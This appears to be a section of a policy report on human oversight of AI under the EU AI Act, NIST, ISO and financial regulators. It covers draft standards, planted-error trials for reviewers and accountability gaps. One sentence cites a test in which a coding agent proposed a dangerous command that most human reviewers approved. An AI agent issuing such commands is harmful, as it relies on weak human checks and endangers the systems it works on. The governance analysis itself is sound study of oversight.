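NIST's framework calls for clear, documented roles. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and for organisations to make someone responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority. The common criticism that such frameworks name outcomes but not who decides what is therefore only partly fair.

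However, NIST's framework calls for a decision on whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't specify who makes that decision or what happens if two departments disagree. Weave, the fashion company, could have documented the roles of its developers, finance team and store managers and still had nobody who could choose between payroll costs and staff morale.

A framework that has to suit both hospitals and fashion companies cannot specify a job title for every decision, but it could require each organisation to name one person for each decision and another to settle disputes.

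### Standards on human oversight

CEN/CENELEC have drafted a more specific European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and its public consultation in Germany ended on 7 October 2026. A companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to the European Commission in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Once the Commission formally lists a finished standard, regulators will presume that a developer who follows it meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

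The draft on oversight is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore be more useful to a developer designing a stop button than to a hospital deciding who is allowed to press it.

To publish AI standards faster, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that these standards can skip the final formal vote if the public consultation has a positive outcome. They will then address comments from the consultation in the next version. A hospital that noticed a gap in the oversight draft this autumn might therefore have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

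The international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, is wider in scope and covers all types of organisation and the whole lifecycle. It reached its ballot stage in November 2025 and was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. It offers guidance, not requirements, so an organisation could follow it selectively.

### Why compliance is hard to test

Even with a finished standard, a regulator may not be able to tell whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues turn Article 14 into sample checklist items, such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

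The insurer could satisfy all three with its original review process, even though that process left most wrong rejections uncorrected.

The insurer would learn more from a trial with planted errors, but such a trial can require many of them. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new screen layout raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 350 planted errors for each layout, or 700 in total. If each reviewer handled ten, the trial would need 70 reviewers. A team of four would have to handle 175 each and might learn to recognise which errors were planted. The insurer would probably need even more than 700, because answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

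The insurer would also need to know what detection rate is high enough. The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum rate, so nobody can say whether 70% is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could later defend whatever they did as the best possible option. The uncertainty may also discourage small businesses without a compliance department from using AI at all.

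Their paper describes these problems but does not test either method. One partial remedy would be to extend Article 9's approach from the system to its overseers. A deployer would choose a measure and a pass mark before launch, explain both to the regulator and report the result. The deployer could still choose an easy measure or a low pass mark, but the regulator could challenge that choice before anyone was harmed.

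### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators now doubt that firms should rely on putting a person in the loop as a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

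Firms had already raised similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that AI agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among members of an advisory group. Firms have an interest in this view because human approvals cost money and delay products, but the test in which most people approved a dangerous command from a coding agent supports it.

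The Financial Stability Board still supports human review. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines meaningful oversight as people having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is a useful addition because Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention it.

The FSB is also more specific than the AI Act about who does what. It describes firms that keep a matrix of who is responsible at each stage of the lifecycle, assign monitoring to staff who did not build the system, and investigate reviewers who approve everything. For AI agents, it suggests that a human approve high-risk actions and that two people authorise payments above a certain value. In October 2026 the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express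 Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

None of this is binding, and the FSB calls its practices a menu. Relying on overall accountability instead of checking outputs also has a weakness. If a senior manager answers for an agent that takes 500 actions a day, but she cannot see what it does or stop it, the firm has only moved the moral crumple zone up to her, and she takes the blame for actions she could not control.

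### What the organisation still has to decide

The AI Act deals best with the overseer's own position. It leaves most of the decisions around her to the organisation:

| Decision | What the Act requires for high-risk systems | What the organisation must settle |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | The developer states its intended purpose | Who chooses when departments disagree |
| Is it ready to launch? | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Who sets the thresholds and who can refuse |
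| Who checks its outputs? | Competent, trained people with authority and support | Caseloads, time and incentives |
| Who stops it? | A way to halt it, and suspension if it presents a risk | Who gives the order, and who does the work meanwhile |
| When does it retire? | No set criterion or date | The criterion, the date and the replacement |

The Dutch tax office's risk model would probably count as high-risk today, because it helped decide who kept a public benefit. Showing an official the scores without explanation would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let overseers interpret outputs. Polish managers who prohibited their advisers from overriding an algorithm would also struggle to show that those advisers had authority.

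The Act would have done less about the ruinous repayments in the Netherlands, which came from a harsh policy on recovering benefits. It would have done less still about Robodebt, even if that scheme had used AI. Its duty to appoint competent overseers would not have given the lawyers, tribunal members and welfare groups who objected any power to stop the scheme, or obliged a minister, who was counting on the savings, to listen to them.
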